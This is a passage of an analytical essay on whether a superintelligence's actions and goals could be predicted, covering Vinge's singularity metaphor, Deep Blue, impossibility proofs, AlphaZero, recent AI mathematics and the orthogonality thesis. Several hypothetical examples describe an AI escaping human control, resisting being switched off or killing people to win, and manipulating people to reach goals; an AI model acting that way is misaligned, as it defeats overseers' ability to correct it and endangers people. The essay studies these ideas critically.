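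The metaphor tends to merge the horizon with the singularity. A horizon blocks observation from outside, but the known laws still hold there, and a physicist outside can calculate what will happen to a falling traveller for almost the whole fall. Prediction from known laws fails only at the singularity. In his *Omni* sentence, Vinge applied "impenetrable" to the singularity, although the word describes a horizon well. Brand made the opposite mistake. After quoting Hawking on the singularity, he wrote that people treat whatever lies beyond "the imagined event horizon" as unknowable.

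### How well does the comparison fit?

Signals cannot get out of a black hole, and they cannot travel from the future to the present either. But the second limit applies to next week as much as to the world after superintelligence. People forecast next week by reasoning forwards from what they know today, and a horizon does not prevent this kind of reasoning. Someone who drops a clock into a black hole can set it beforehand and work out what it will read as it falls. The developers of an AI system are in a similar position, since they choose much of what goes into it. Unlike someone who stays outside a black hole, they will also see what happened if they survive the transition.

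The few types of information that Vinge had in mind are mass, electric charge and spin. According to general relativity, these are the only properties of a settled black hole that outsiders can measure. (Quantum theory complicates this, because it implies that black holes slowly evaporate, and physicists still argue about how information gets out.) Astronomers can use these three numbers to calculate the orbits of nearby stars, but they cannot tell what kind of matter fell into the hole. Seen from outside, a black hole is one of the simplest objects in nature to predict. The comparison therefore counts against the claim that nothing can be known about a superintelligence. It suggests that outsiders might know a few of its general features very well but none of its inner details.

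The impossibility of return fits AI better, although in a black hole it follows from the shape of space-time, while with AI it would depend on circumstances, such as whether people could still switch the systems off and how much they had come to rely on them. Superintelligence might well change the world irreversibly, which is close to what Ulam reported. But an irreversible outcome can be easy to predict, as when someone burns a letter and it turns to ash.

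People might not notice the crossing at first, because slow and explosive growth look much alike early on, and an explosion could be under way before anyone could confirm it. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, distinguished a soft takeoff, which takes years and whose beginning and end people may argue about, from a hard takeoff, which takes perhaps less than 100 hours and has no obvious precursors. The traveller's uneventful crossing resembles a soft takeoff, since people could hardly overlook a hard one, even if it surprised them. But a soft takeoff may have no exact boundary, whereas an event horizon has an exact position whether or not the traveller can feel it.

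The breakdown of known laws is the weakest part of the comparison. A superintelligence would obey the laws of physics. Models of economies, politics and technical progress might fail, since most of them assume that humans do the thinking. In a passage that Brand quotes from Vinge's fiction, the singularity is "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied". This has happened before, as when factories made models of wages in a farming economy stop working and economists built new ones. The SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* entry fairly describes technology accelerating "off the map", but areas off a map have often just not been surveyed yet.

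Vinge accepted this modest reading when he answered his critics in 1998. He said he had borrowed the word from general relativity, and that physicists had no doubt taken it from mathematics, where it suggests a place where "a smooth simple model fails" and a more complicated description is needed. He denied that anything would become infinite and agreed that the term's false suggestion of infinity was probably its greatest weakness. However, in the passage that Brand quotes, Vinge says in the next sentence that the new models are "beyond our intelligence". That is a claim about minds, and it needs separate support because nothing in the physics of black holes supports it.

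### A limit that depends on the observer

Earlier inventions had consequences that people did not expect but could understand afterwards. Vinge argued, by analogy with animals, that the consequences of superhuman intelligence would be unintelligible to people. He told Lightspeed that if a time machine brought Mark Twain to the twenty-first century, people could explain the modern world to him in a day or two, but nobody could explain it to a goldfish.

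This limit depends on the observer's intelligence, whereas a horizon blocks every observer equally. It also differs from an older idea with a similar name. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* recounts that the nineteenth-century physicist James Clerk Maxwell wrote of "singular points", such as the position of a rock balanced on a mountainside, where an imperceptible push decides which valley it will fall into. The rock is visible and the laws that govern it are well known, but nobody can measure it precisely enough to predict its path. Better instruments would help with Maxwell's rock, and a better theory would help at the centre of a black hole, but according to Vinge's analogy, people would need a better mind to overcome this limit.

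It follows that the limit would be in a different place for different observers. A friend of Vinge's in robotics accepted his forecast except for the claim that the world after the singularity would be unintelligible. The friend expected it to make sense to anyone "riding the curve of increasing intelligence", as he intended to do. Bostrom (1997) argued in *Re: Black Goo*, a post to a mailing list, that if the singularity is by definition the point past which prediction becomes meaningless, it would not occur for someone who found a way to make a meaningful prediction, however fast technology was advancing. The existence of a black hole, by contrast, does not depend on what an astronomer knows about it.

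Vinge conceded much of this. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, passed on a message in which Vinge agreed that a person who became greater than human would more properly see a "horizon". He seems to have meant the ordinary kind, which recedes as one walks towards it. He still preferred "singularity" because "horizon" sounded too much like past technological changes, which human minds had been flexible enough to absorb. "Horizon" also implied that the person who set out would be the same person who arrived, which Vinge doubted. He compared the change to a newly fertilised egg becoming a child, which is too large a change to describe as the egg moving on to better things. A black hole's horizon has neither of these drawbacks, since nobody absorbs the change and returns, but Vinge does not mention it in the message.

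### Three claims in one word

In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson complained that conversations about the singularity never stayed on one topic long enough to examine it. So in 1998 he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version, and 13 did.

Bostrom was one of them, and he found three separate claims in Vinge, which he called verticality (technological development becomes extremely fast), superintelligence (people create minds greater than their own) and unpredictability (nobody can know what comes afterwards). He asked whether, if the first two turned out to be true and the third false, we should say that there was no singularity or that there was one and Vinge was wrong about its nature. He considered this a purely verbal question, but worth settling so that people would not talk past each other. The term has not become clearer since. In *An overview of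 models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) lists nine meanings, including "prediction horizon", and complains that the word has led critics to assume a mathematical infinity and dismiss the whole subject as unphysical.

Bostrom doubted that unpredictability would follow even if the other two claims were true. He pointed out that it is a very strong claim, because it means that we lack knowledge of the later world and cannot obtain it. He predicted that a superintelligence would probably start a wave of colonisation that spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If there were several competing agents, economic reasoning would let people predict some of their behaviour. He also thought that people could influence a superintelligence's values and infer a good deal about the future from them.

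These predictions are open to dispute. The colonisation wave, for example, depends on the superintelligence having some use for distant matter, and without one it might not expand. But Bostrom didn't need every prediction to be right. A single useful prediction with better odds than guesswork would refute the claim that none is possible. The physicist Michael Nielsen, another of the commentators, defined prediction as giving some outcomes higher probability than others, as people could before the 1996 American presidential election without being certain who would win. If a superintelligence were totally unpredictable in this sense, nobody could even say that it was more likely to obey the speed limit of light than to break it. Vinge granted that Nielsen had good examples of goals that would remain unattainable.

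The unpredictability claim has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, nothing useful can be known in advance about the world after superintelligence. In the weak version, much about that world cannot be foreseen, but some general features can.

Vinge supported both the strong and the weak claim. In the *Omni* column, he made the strong claim that "the world will pass far beyond our understanding". In his 1998 reply, he expected progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past", and in the 2005 talk he described what lies beyond the singularity as "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before". "Less" is compatible with knowing the general features that the weak claim allows. Vinge called this weaker version the "mild form" of his claim and thought it was still very credible, but he admitted that his intuition still favoured the strong version.

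Vinge acknowledged in his reply to Hanson that he had no decisive argument for that intuition. Hanson had objected that goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of any abstract thought. Humans can think abstractly and already know a fair amount about minds in general, so they might understand a much more capable mind at least in outline. Vinge had come to find this increasingly plausible. He imagined a superhuman whose conscious self was not much deeper than a person's but whose "intuition" was extraordinarily good because of a vast amount of unconscious coordination. He thought people could picture such a creature fairly easily, since most of what happens in their own minds is also unconscious.

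Even creatures without understanding can make some predictions. Hal Finney, a programmer who joined the open discussion that followed, pointed out that butterflies avoid large animals, including humans. Some humans do want to catch them, so the butterflies' crude model of people works for the one purpose they use it for. They can't tell a collector from a gardener, but they lose very little by flying away from both.

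## Why a smarter agent's actions are hard to predict when its results may not be

Finney's butterflies can't predict which path a walker will take across a meadow, but they don't need to. Humans may likewise be unable to predict a superintelligence's actions but able to predict other things about it that matter more. Step 3 of the argument is only about its actions, and the best case for that step comes from chess.

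### Vinge's principle

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997. If a weaker player could always predict Deep Blue's next move, that player could make the same moves against Kasparov and play as well as Deep Blue, and so would not be weaker. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in Arbital's online encyclopedia of AI alignment, generalizes this to any domain too complicated for perfect play, where less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. Anyone who writes a program that plays better than they do therefore cannot foresee its exact moves.

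The argument is valid, but it only rules out predicting every move. Many chess positions have one sensible move, such as recapturing a queen, which a beginner can predict. A good amateur might predict nine out of ten of Deep Blue's moves and still lose every game because of the tenth. The argument also applies only to decisions. Someone can predict that a sprinter will run 100 metres in ten seconds without being able to run that fast, so an agent whose advantage lies in strength, money or better equipment may be entirely predictable.

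The principle fails in a simple domain such as tic-tac-toe, where a person who has learned perfect play can foresee a perfect opponent's replies, apart from choices between equally good ones. But Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* warns that every game takes place inside the real world, so a game's simplicity makes an agent predictable only if the agent cannot act outside the game. A person who knew perfect play could not rely on it to predict a tic-tac-toe machine that could use its own transistors as a radio transmitter, reach the internet and pay a bystander to punch its opponent.

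Arbital also includes the condition "without machine aid". A reader of the entry objected that a person could work out Deep Blue's exact move by following its program with pencil and paper. This is correct in principle, but Deep Blue examined up to about 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in a three-minute move. A person who evaluated one position a minute, without sleeping, would need nearly 70,000 years to reproduce that move. Because the obstacle is time, Deep Blue's advantage resembles Vinge's weak superhumanity more than the strong kind.

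Engineers can get around this obstacle by running a copy of the program on a second computer. If the program contains no element of chance, the copy will make the same move in the same position. Engineers test most software this way, and the method would work on a superintelligence too, but with two drawbacks. The test covers only the situations that the testers think of, and the copy would itself be a superintelligence, so running it may be as dangerous as the event the test is supposed to predict.

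An agent that is hard to predict isn't necessarily intelligent, since even dice are unpredictable. Arbital points out that a program less competent than a human might still surprise people by searching options that humans tend to overlook, and that most anecdotes about surprising algorithms fit this description. A surprising action is therefore weak evidence of superior intelligence until it also turns out to work.

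### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Deep Blue's programmers could not foresee its moves, but they knew that it would play to win and would usually succeed. Being uncertain about an agent's actions but confident about the result is called Vingean uncertainty. It can seem paradoxical, since the moves alone determine the result of a chess game.

Suppose a spectator looks at a chess position with 20 legal moves, has no idea which one Deep Blue will choose, and gives each a probability of 5%. Another player, RandomBlue, chooses its moves at random using the spectator's probabilities, so in this position it picks each move 5% of the time. The spectator has the same expectations about the next move for both players, even though Deep Blue would beat almost anyone and RandomBlue would lose to a beginner.

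Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about the toss of a fair coin. For 20 equally likely moves, it is log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. If the spectator gives Deep Blue a 99% chance of beating an amateur, the uncertainty about whether it will win is

−0.99 × log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 × log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.08 bits.

If Deep Blue makes 40 moves in a game, each from 20 equally likely options, the uncertainty about its moves adds up to about 173 bits, but the uncertainty about the result is still 0.08 bits.

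RandomBlue would not become a strong player if it drew its moves from an expert's forecast instead. Suppose the expert puts 95% of the probability on sound moves and 5% on blunders, because the expert cannot always tell the difference. Deep Blue usually can, and avoids the blunders, so the 5% reflects the expert's ignorance rather than Deep Blue's chance of blundering. But RandomBlue would blunder on 5% of its moves, so it would get through 40 moves without a blunder in only about 13% of games.

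The spectator should also respond differently to surprising moves from the two players. If RandomBlue makes a move that looks bad, the move probably is bad and has improved its opponent's prospects. If Deep Blue makes the same move, the spectator should suspect that it has a strength they missed, and should think better of it than before. Vingean uncertainty arises when people know how an agent chooses but cannot work out what it will choose. A spectator with unlimited time to think would not face it, because they could calculate Deep Blue's moves in advance.

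All this confidence depends on knowing the agent's goal. Suppose that the spectator thinks Deep Blue is equally likely to be playing to win and playing to lose, and that it would succeed 99% of the time either way. The chance that it wins is then 50%, and the uncertainty about the result is one full bit, the most that a question with two possible answers can have. Making the program stronger would not help the spectator at all. (Whether people can know the goal of an advanced AI is a separate problem.)

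Confidence in the result also depends on the strength of the agent's opposition. Against Kasparov in 1997, Deep Blue won two games, lost one and drew three. If those were the true odds for another game, the uncertainty about the result would be about 1.5 bits, more than for a coin toss, even though Deep Blue's goal was clearly to win. An agent must therefore be much more capable than its opposition, not just much more capable than the people forecasting it, for them to be confident of the result. If several superintelligences with conflicting goals emerged at about the same time, people could know all their goals and still not know which agent would prevail.

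In chess, most people care only about the result, but elsewhere they also care how an agent achieves it. Arbital gives the example of showing a sketch of an air conditioner to people in the eleventh century who want a cooler house. They would not recognise it as a solution because they would not know the facts that explain why it works. If they trusted the inventor's aims and ability, they could still predict a cool house, but not the electricity bill or the damage that some twentieth-century refrigerants did to the ozone layer.

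### Impossibility proofs

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy tries to prove this unpredictability by contradiction in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019). If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, he argues, that person could make the same decisions and would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

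Yampolskiy's proof generalizes the Deep Blue argument and has the same limits. He defines unpredictability as the inability to predict "precisely and consistently" what specific actions a system will take, even when its final goals are known, and the proof works only for that demanding standard. He accepts that people can do better than random guessing, and he cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to fixed rules. For some of these grids, the only way to find the exact state at a later time is to run every step, yet a coarser description that ignores individual cells can be predictable. Similarly, people might be able to foresee a superintelligence's broad tendencies even if they can't foresee its individual steps.

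Unpredictability doesn't by itself rule out a safety guarantee, although Yampolskiy concludes that it will "forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility". Anyone who has checked the part of Deep Blue's code that lists the legal moves can be certain that it will never move a bishop straight up the board, without being able to predict any of its bishop moves. A safety guarantee likewise excludes a class of actions and leaves open which of the others the agent will take. The difficulty is that nobody can define a harmless action in a line or two, as a programmer can define a legal bishop move. Yampolskiy makes a stronger point when he observes that there are infinitely many ways to reach any desirable state of the world, and that most of them have unwanted side effects.

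Other impossibility arguments come from the theory of computation. In 1936, Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. In 1953, Henry Rice extended the result to almost every question about what programs do. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies such results to alignment and includes the standard proof.

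No checker can decide, for every program, whether it will ever print the word "attack". Suppose one existed. For any program M and input w, we could write a new program that runs M on w with M's output suppressed, then prints "attack" if M stops. The new program prints "attack" if and only if M stops on w, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which Turing showed to be impossible. The same construction works for any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, including harmlessness.

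The theorem rules out a general method for deciding whether each possible AI program is safe, but *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) stresses that it does not rule out settling the question for a particular program. A program with the single instruction to print "hello" and stop will clearly never print "attack". In an essay on what they call the prediction problem, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give the example of a pocket calculator. No general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will behave like a calculator, because someone could write one that adds correctly only until some other program stops. Engineers still make reliable calculators because they only have to write one program they can understand, not certify every possible program.

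*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) makes this point constructively. It proves that alignment is undecidable for an arbitrary AI, then proposes a way to avoid the problem. Developers would start with a few basic models that provably have the desired property and combine them only through operations that provably preserve it. They could build infinitely many systems this way, each with a guarantee. Developers don't build today's language models like this. Training produces a large network whose parts have no such proofs, so in practice the models are closer to the arbitrary program than to the calculator. This results from how companies now build AI, which Rice's theorem does not require.

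The theorem also fits the horizon picture poorly because it has nothing to do with intelligence. It applies to a ten-line script as much as to a superintelligence, and it limits a superintelligence's predictions as much as a human's. Vinge's claim was about a gap between two kinds of mind, but undecidability would remain if all minds were equally intelligent. The theorem also applies only to idealised machines with unlimited memory. For a real computer with finite memory, there is a method for deciding whether a program will stop, though for most programs it would take far too long to be useful.

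Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that the halting problem proves too little, and they offer an argument specific to intelligent agents. They claim that no intelligent system can predict the result of its own deliberation with certainty, because it has to weigh the reasons before it knows which conclusion they support. Suppose someone found a fairly simple method for predicting whether a particular AI would act harmfully. The AI, being intelligent, could use the method on itself and learn the outcome of its deliberation before deliberating. Since that is impossible, they conclude that the method cannot exist.

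The argument's opening claim is its weak point. A judge considering a sentence may not know how many months she will impose, but she already knows she will not order a flogging. Her values and the law have excluded most kinds of sentence before she starts, so deliberation often settles only the details. A safety prediction is about the kind of action an agent will take. The argument also concerns certainty, which engineers don't have about bridges or aircraft either. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more persuasive when they say that the burden of proof lies with whoever claims that a system is safe. To claim that a trained model is safe, someone needs evidence about that model, and the failure of an impossibility proof does not provide any.

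### What people can know about a mind they cannot match

Vinge's goldfish analogy suggests that even the broad category might be beyond human understanding. Hanson's answer, that goldfish lack abstract thought altogether, rests on a distinction from the theory of language and computation. Some systems can express only a fixed, narrow range of things, while general systems, given enough time and memory, can express or compute anything that any other general system can. A cheap computer is slower than a supercomputer and has less storage, but in principle it could run all the same programs. If humans became general in this sense when they acquired language, the gap between a goldfish and a person differs in kind from the gap between a person and a superintelligence.

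"In principle" matters a great deal here, as the 70,000 years of pencil work show. A person could also follow every step of a calculation without understanding it. Hanson's partial answer was that individuals have limits on complexity that humanity as a whole does not. Groups already understand things, and manage systems, that no single member could. He also pointed out that researchers had learned a great deal about quantum computers within a few years, before anyone had built a useful one. None of this contradicts Vinge's principle. A physicist can know what a quantum computer can do without being able to work out its next answer, and people might know a superintelligence in the same way.

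Hanson's reply makes the goldfish analogy much weaker, but it does not show that people would understand a superintelligence in time for that to be useful. If a superintelligence made a thousand decisions a second and a team needed ten years to explain one of them, the generality of human intelligence would be of little help.

Nielsen instead looked for things that no agent could do, however intelligent. According to special relativity, a faster-than-light signal would let someone send messages into the past, so physicists have good reason to think such signals are impossible. In 1982, two groups found that quantum mechanics forbids any device that copies an unknown quantum state. The proof uses only elementary facts that physicists had known since the 1920s. Nielsen took this as a sign that people could learn much more about the limits of future technology just by working out what present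 theories imply.

Nielsen expected the theory of computation to be another source of limits. For example, the Succinct Circuit Value problem is to find the output of an enormous logic circuit from a compact description of it. Mathematicians have proved that no ordinary computer can solve this problem efficiently. But Nielsen acknowledged in 1998 that almost none of the important questions about the difficulty of computation had been answered.

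AI has since answered some of them. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP and VNP are different, which researchers had regarded since the late 1970s as a warm-up for the P versus NP problem. As the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, this means that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent, a certain function of a table of numbers, grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. A day later, OpenAI settled how quickly anyone can multiply two such tables. The method taught in schools takes about n³ steps for tables with n rows and n columns, and the lowest possible exponent is exactly 9/4. For n = 10,000, ignoring constant factors, that is a billion steps instead of a trillion. Even a superintelligence could not find a method that takes close to n² steps, or 100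 million.

These results constrain the systems that found them and every successor. They also show how unreliable unproven guesses about limits can be. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Aaronson recalls that colleagues had often expressed extreme confidence that the exponent was 2.

Limits of this sort still leave an enormous number of possibilities open, and they apply only to the methods they cover. Yampolskiy quotes the observation that ordinary chemical reagents will not change lead into gold, however clever the agent that mixes them. The word "chemical" is essential, because physicists can change one element into another with nuclear reactions, which no chemist of 1850 would have thought of. Similarly, a proof that no fast method breaks a certain cipher would not stop an agent from persuading an employee to reveal the key. Yampolskiy also quotes the opposite argument,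 that people in the tenth century could not have anticipated the strategies of the twentieth, and that nobody should assume theirs is the first generation to know the real laws of the universe. Nielsen himself was unsure whether anyone could say much about future social and political institutions, since people forecast these badly even in the present.

### Evidence from chess

Until recently, nobody could test whether humans can understand what a superhuman system knows. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested this with AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess program. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without seeing human games, so its knowledge need not resemble a grandmaster's.

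AlphaZero represents each position as a long list of numbers. The researchers looked for patterns in those numbers that were stronger along the line of play AlphaZero preferred than along the lines it rejected. They treated each pattern as a candidate concept and kept only those that were teachable, meaning that another AI improved at related positions after training on examples, and new, meaning that they captured something present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones. In one of the resulting positions, most strong players would continue the attack on the black king with a rook capture. AlphaZero instead withdraws its queen to the back rank and slowly regroups on the other side of the board, which is the only plan that keeps its advantage.

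Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to similar ones, and tried again with new puzzles. According to the study's preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles in all. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42% and from 38% to 44%.

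A correct answer was the move AlphaZero would make, so the scores measure how well the champions could predict it. Before the lesson, they were right about a quarter of the time on average, as one would expect from Vinge's principle, given that the positions were chosen to be unfamiliar. Afterwards, they were right a little under half the time. Humans could therefore learn some of what AlphaZero knew, even though no human had discovered it.

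The study is small, and its authors call it preliminary. Each phase had only 12 to 16 puzzles, so the smallest improvement was one extra puzzle. The filter also kept only concepts that another AI could learn from examples, so the study cannot show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is teachable. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, an earlier paper, gives some reason for optimism because it reports that many familiar human chess concepts can be recovered from the network. Humans and AlphaZero learn very differently, but they arrived at some of the same ideas because they were playing the same game. Nobody knows whether this would also happen in a domain with less rigid rules.

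### Evidence from mathematics

Mathematics is a harder test, because AI systems now find things there that people had sought for decades. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length, using only addition and multiplication. It conjectured that if such a map can be undone locally, so that no two points very close together land on the same spot, then it can be undone everywhere. On 20 July 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a map on lists of three numbers that refutes it. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that the announcement credited the AI system Claude Fable with work that led to the map, and that several independent computer verifications appeared the same day.

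The map fits on three lines. It sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same place, (−1/4, 0, 0), and anyone who knows school algebra can confirm this in a few minutes. Finding the map was harder, and a blind search would almost certainly have failed. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on the blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao counted 1,329 equations that a map of this size would have to satisfy, while a typical polynomial of the same degree has only 120 adjustable numbers.

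Nobody had foreseen the example, but within a day mathematicians could partly explain why it works. It comes from multiplying a simple expression by a more complicated one. A product of three factors A, B and C can be split as A times BC, B times AC or C times AB. All three give the same product, which is why three different points land in the same place. Tao still had no fully satisfying geometric reason for one step, which he called a miracle.

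Unlike in the Jacobian case, experts had foreseen the answer to the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. Aaronson and Andris Ambainis proposed it in the late 2000s. It implies that a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. If a quantum computer looks T times, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial of degree at most 2T in the bits of the data. The conjecture is that if this polynomial varies noticeably, at least one bit has a noticeable influence on it. An ordinary computer can then read the most influential bit, then the most influential one remaining, and so on until the polynomial varies so little that the computer can predict the quantum computer's answer.

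PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) describes how the startup Physical Superintelligence ran a research system on a non-public Anthropic model and had a complete proof on the third day. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted it. Four researchers at Stanford, who had proved a special case in August, read the full proof and wrote that it brings earlier ideas together "in a rather magical way". Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, notes that most of his colleagues had not believed in the speed-ups that the conjecture rules out. He thinks people would very likely have found a proof themselves given some more years. Much as Deep Blue's spectators could predict that it would win but not which moves it would make, the experts were right that the conjecture was true but could not foresee how it would be proved.

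The multiplication exponent fits the chess model less well. People could predict that a strong enough system trying to settle the question would succeed, but they couldn't predict the answer, and many were confident of the wrong one. When an agent's goal is to find something out, outsiders who know the goal can predict only that they will get a correct answer. The same would be true of a superintelligence that wanted to do whatever is best for humanity, if it knew better than people what that is.

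Even without AI, a proof can be much harder to find than to check. When Hao Huang proved another old conjecture without AI in 2019, Aaronson estimated in *Sensitivity Conjecture resolved* that finding the proof had been hundreds of thousands or millions of times harder than fully grasping it. But some AI proofs are now too long for anyone to read. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge's proof of the hypothesis with Anthropic's models runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean code. Reading one line a second for eight hours every day would take about 20 months. People can trust the result because they trust Lean, a far simpler program than the models that wrote the proof. But Aaronson expects that understanding the recent results may take years.

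Mathematics is unusually well suited to checking because people can state exactly what they want proved, and examining a proof changes nothing in the world. A plan for running a power grid or a central bank is harder to check. Some of its effects appear only after someone carries it out, and a checker can test it only against the requirements that people thought to write down.

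## Could its goals be known in advance?

Step 4 of the argument is about what a superintelligence would want. If nobody could know its goals, people could foresee little beyond the limits set by physics and mathematics. They would be worse off than Deep Blue's spectators, who at least knew that the machine was playing to win.

Humans could fail to anticipate a superintelligence's goal for three reasons. Training could instil a goal the developers didn't intend, so that an AI meant to make patients healthy instead tries to get them to report that they feel well. The goal could change later, as the system redesigns itself or builds successors. Or humans might lack the concepts to state the goal. Each problem can occur without the others. Developers might instil exactly the right goal, and a later redesign could still change it. An unintended goal, such as making paperclips, might be easy to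 state.

### Bostrom's case for partial prediction

In 1998, Bostrom suggested that people could infer the future from a superintelligence's values, because its technology would let it make the world conform to them. He called his forecast the track hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the only plausible values are a fairly small number that many of the most influential people will hold when the first superintelligence arrives. Each value defines an end state that contains as much of the valued thing as possible, and once events are on the track to one of these end states, they continue until they reach it.

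Someone who knew what a superintelligence valued might still know little about the outcome. If it valued pleasure, people could predict that it would arrange the universe to contain as much pleasure as possible, but they might not know what physical structure would achieve this or what such pleasure would feel like.

The one exception to the hypothesis is that the creators might make a serious mistake and build in values they did not intend. Bostrom saw nothing implausible about a superintelligence whose sole purpose was to turn matter into park benches, but he found it hard to imagine why anybody would choose to build one. Fourteen years later, he took the exception much more seriously, writing in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) that an AI whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi is probably easier to build than one that values human welfare. If a good goal is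 too hard to specify, an AI could end up with a bad one that nobody chose.

The 2012 paper introduced the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom defined "intelligence" as skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. He allowed for a few exceptions. A very simple system could not hold very complicated goals, for example, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

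The thesis might seem to make a superintelligence's goals unknowable, but Bostrom denied that this follows and described three routes to predicting them:

- Design. If the designers can make an agent stably pursue a goal of their choice, anyone who knows their choice can predict the agent's goal before the agent exists.
- Inheritance. An AI made by copying a human brain in detail might keep that person's motives, even after later enhancement, though the copying or the enhancement could corrupt them.
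- Instrumental convergence. Some instrumental goals are useful for almost any final goal, so an intelligent agent will probably adopt them whatever else it wants.

Prediction through design is the track hypothesis with its condition stated explicitly, and it fails if the designers make a mistake. Today's developers train models on human writing rather than copying brains, and this training may pass on some human motives more loosely. If the creators fail completely, only instrumental convergence still helps with prediction. It should also work better for more intelligent agents, because they are more likely to notice which means would serve their ends. In this respect, a superintelligence would be easier to predict than a less intelligent machine, which is the opposite of what the horizon metaphor suggests.

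### Can any goal go with any intelligence?

Orthogonality is a claim about which minds are possible. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrow version of it, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe. Chess programs give a simple illustration. If a programmer reverses the scores that a program gives to winning and losing, its search will find ways to lose just as effectively as it used to find ways to win.

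A mind can be possible without being likely. A printing press can print any text, but it nearly always prints the one the printer has set. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that writers defend the modest claim about possibility but then rely on a much stronger one, which exaggerates the chance of hostile AI. Bostrom noted that the orthogonality thesis does not imply that giving a superintelligence any particular goal would be easy in practice.

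In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) object that the usual argument for danger uses "intelligence" in two senses. To escape human control, an AI would need general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. But orthogonality is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, or skill at reaching a given goal. Generally intelligent beings can also ask whether a goal is worth having. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both to enjoy it, and let the child win.

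Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program. In the usual story, it can work out that it cannot win if people switch it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. But it never realises that some things are more important than winning at Go. They see no reason why it would reach the first two conclusions but not the third.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the program could certainly consider the thought but need not accept it. To reflect on a goal, an agent needs some standard for comparing goals. If an AI that wants only paperclips asks whether it should care about ecosystems instead, its standard is the number of paperclips, and by that standard it should nearly always keep its goal. Häggström describes one exception. A more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip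 it finds unless the first AI adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and offers to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if it does. The first AI agrees only because the deal serves its original goal.

This reply works for an agent with a single, exactly defined goal. Häggström admits that it is somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable goals of this kind are possible, which is part of the theory he is defending. People often revise their goals because they have many vague and conflicting ones. The adult at the chessboard, for example, gives up winning because they already care about the child. An AI with many competing goals might revise some of them the same way.

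Reflecting on its goals would make a superintelligence's goals harder to foresee, and would not make it benevolent. Someone torn between loyalty and honesty, for example, could choose either after reflecting. So if Müller and Cannon are right that a superintelligence would revise its goals, the case for step 4 gets stronger, unless people can predict where its reflection would lead.

### Would it discover what is right?

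One hopeful answer is that reflection leads to moral truth, so a sufficiently intelligent agent would become good. Yudkowsky, who is now one of the most pessimistic writers on AI, argued for this view in a 1998 essay. He reasoned that either some things are really worth doing or nothing is. The possibility that nothing is gives people no reason to do one thing rather than another. If something is, a superintelligence would be more likely than any human to find out what it is, and would then do it. He concluded that people should build a superintelligence quickly and need not settle ethics first.

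Yudkowsky gave up this view in the early 2000s and later described it as a serious mistake. Its weak point is the assumption that a machine would do what it knew to be right. A program that searches for the actions that produce the most paperclips has no step that checks whether paperclips are worth producing, and learning a moral fact would not add one. In *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008), he argued more generally that minds are physical systems, and that for any argument that persuades one mind, there could be another mind it would not persuade.

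Some major philosophers have held views that support the younger Yudkowsky's. Kant held that more rational beings have a better grasp of what is moral and a stronger motive to do it. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. If one basic preference can be irrational, a preference for turning the world into paperclips might be too.

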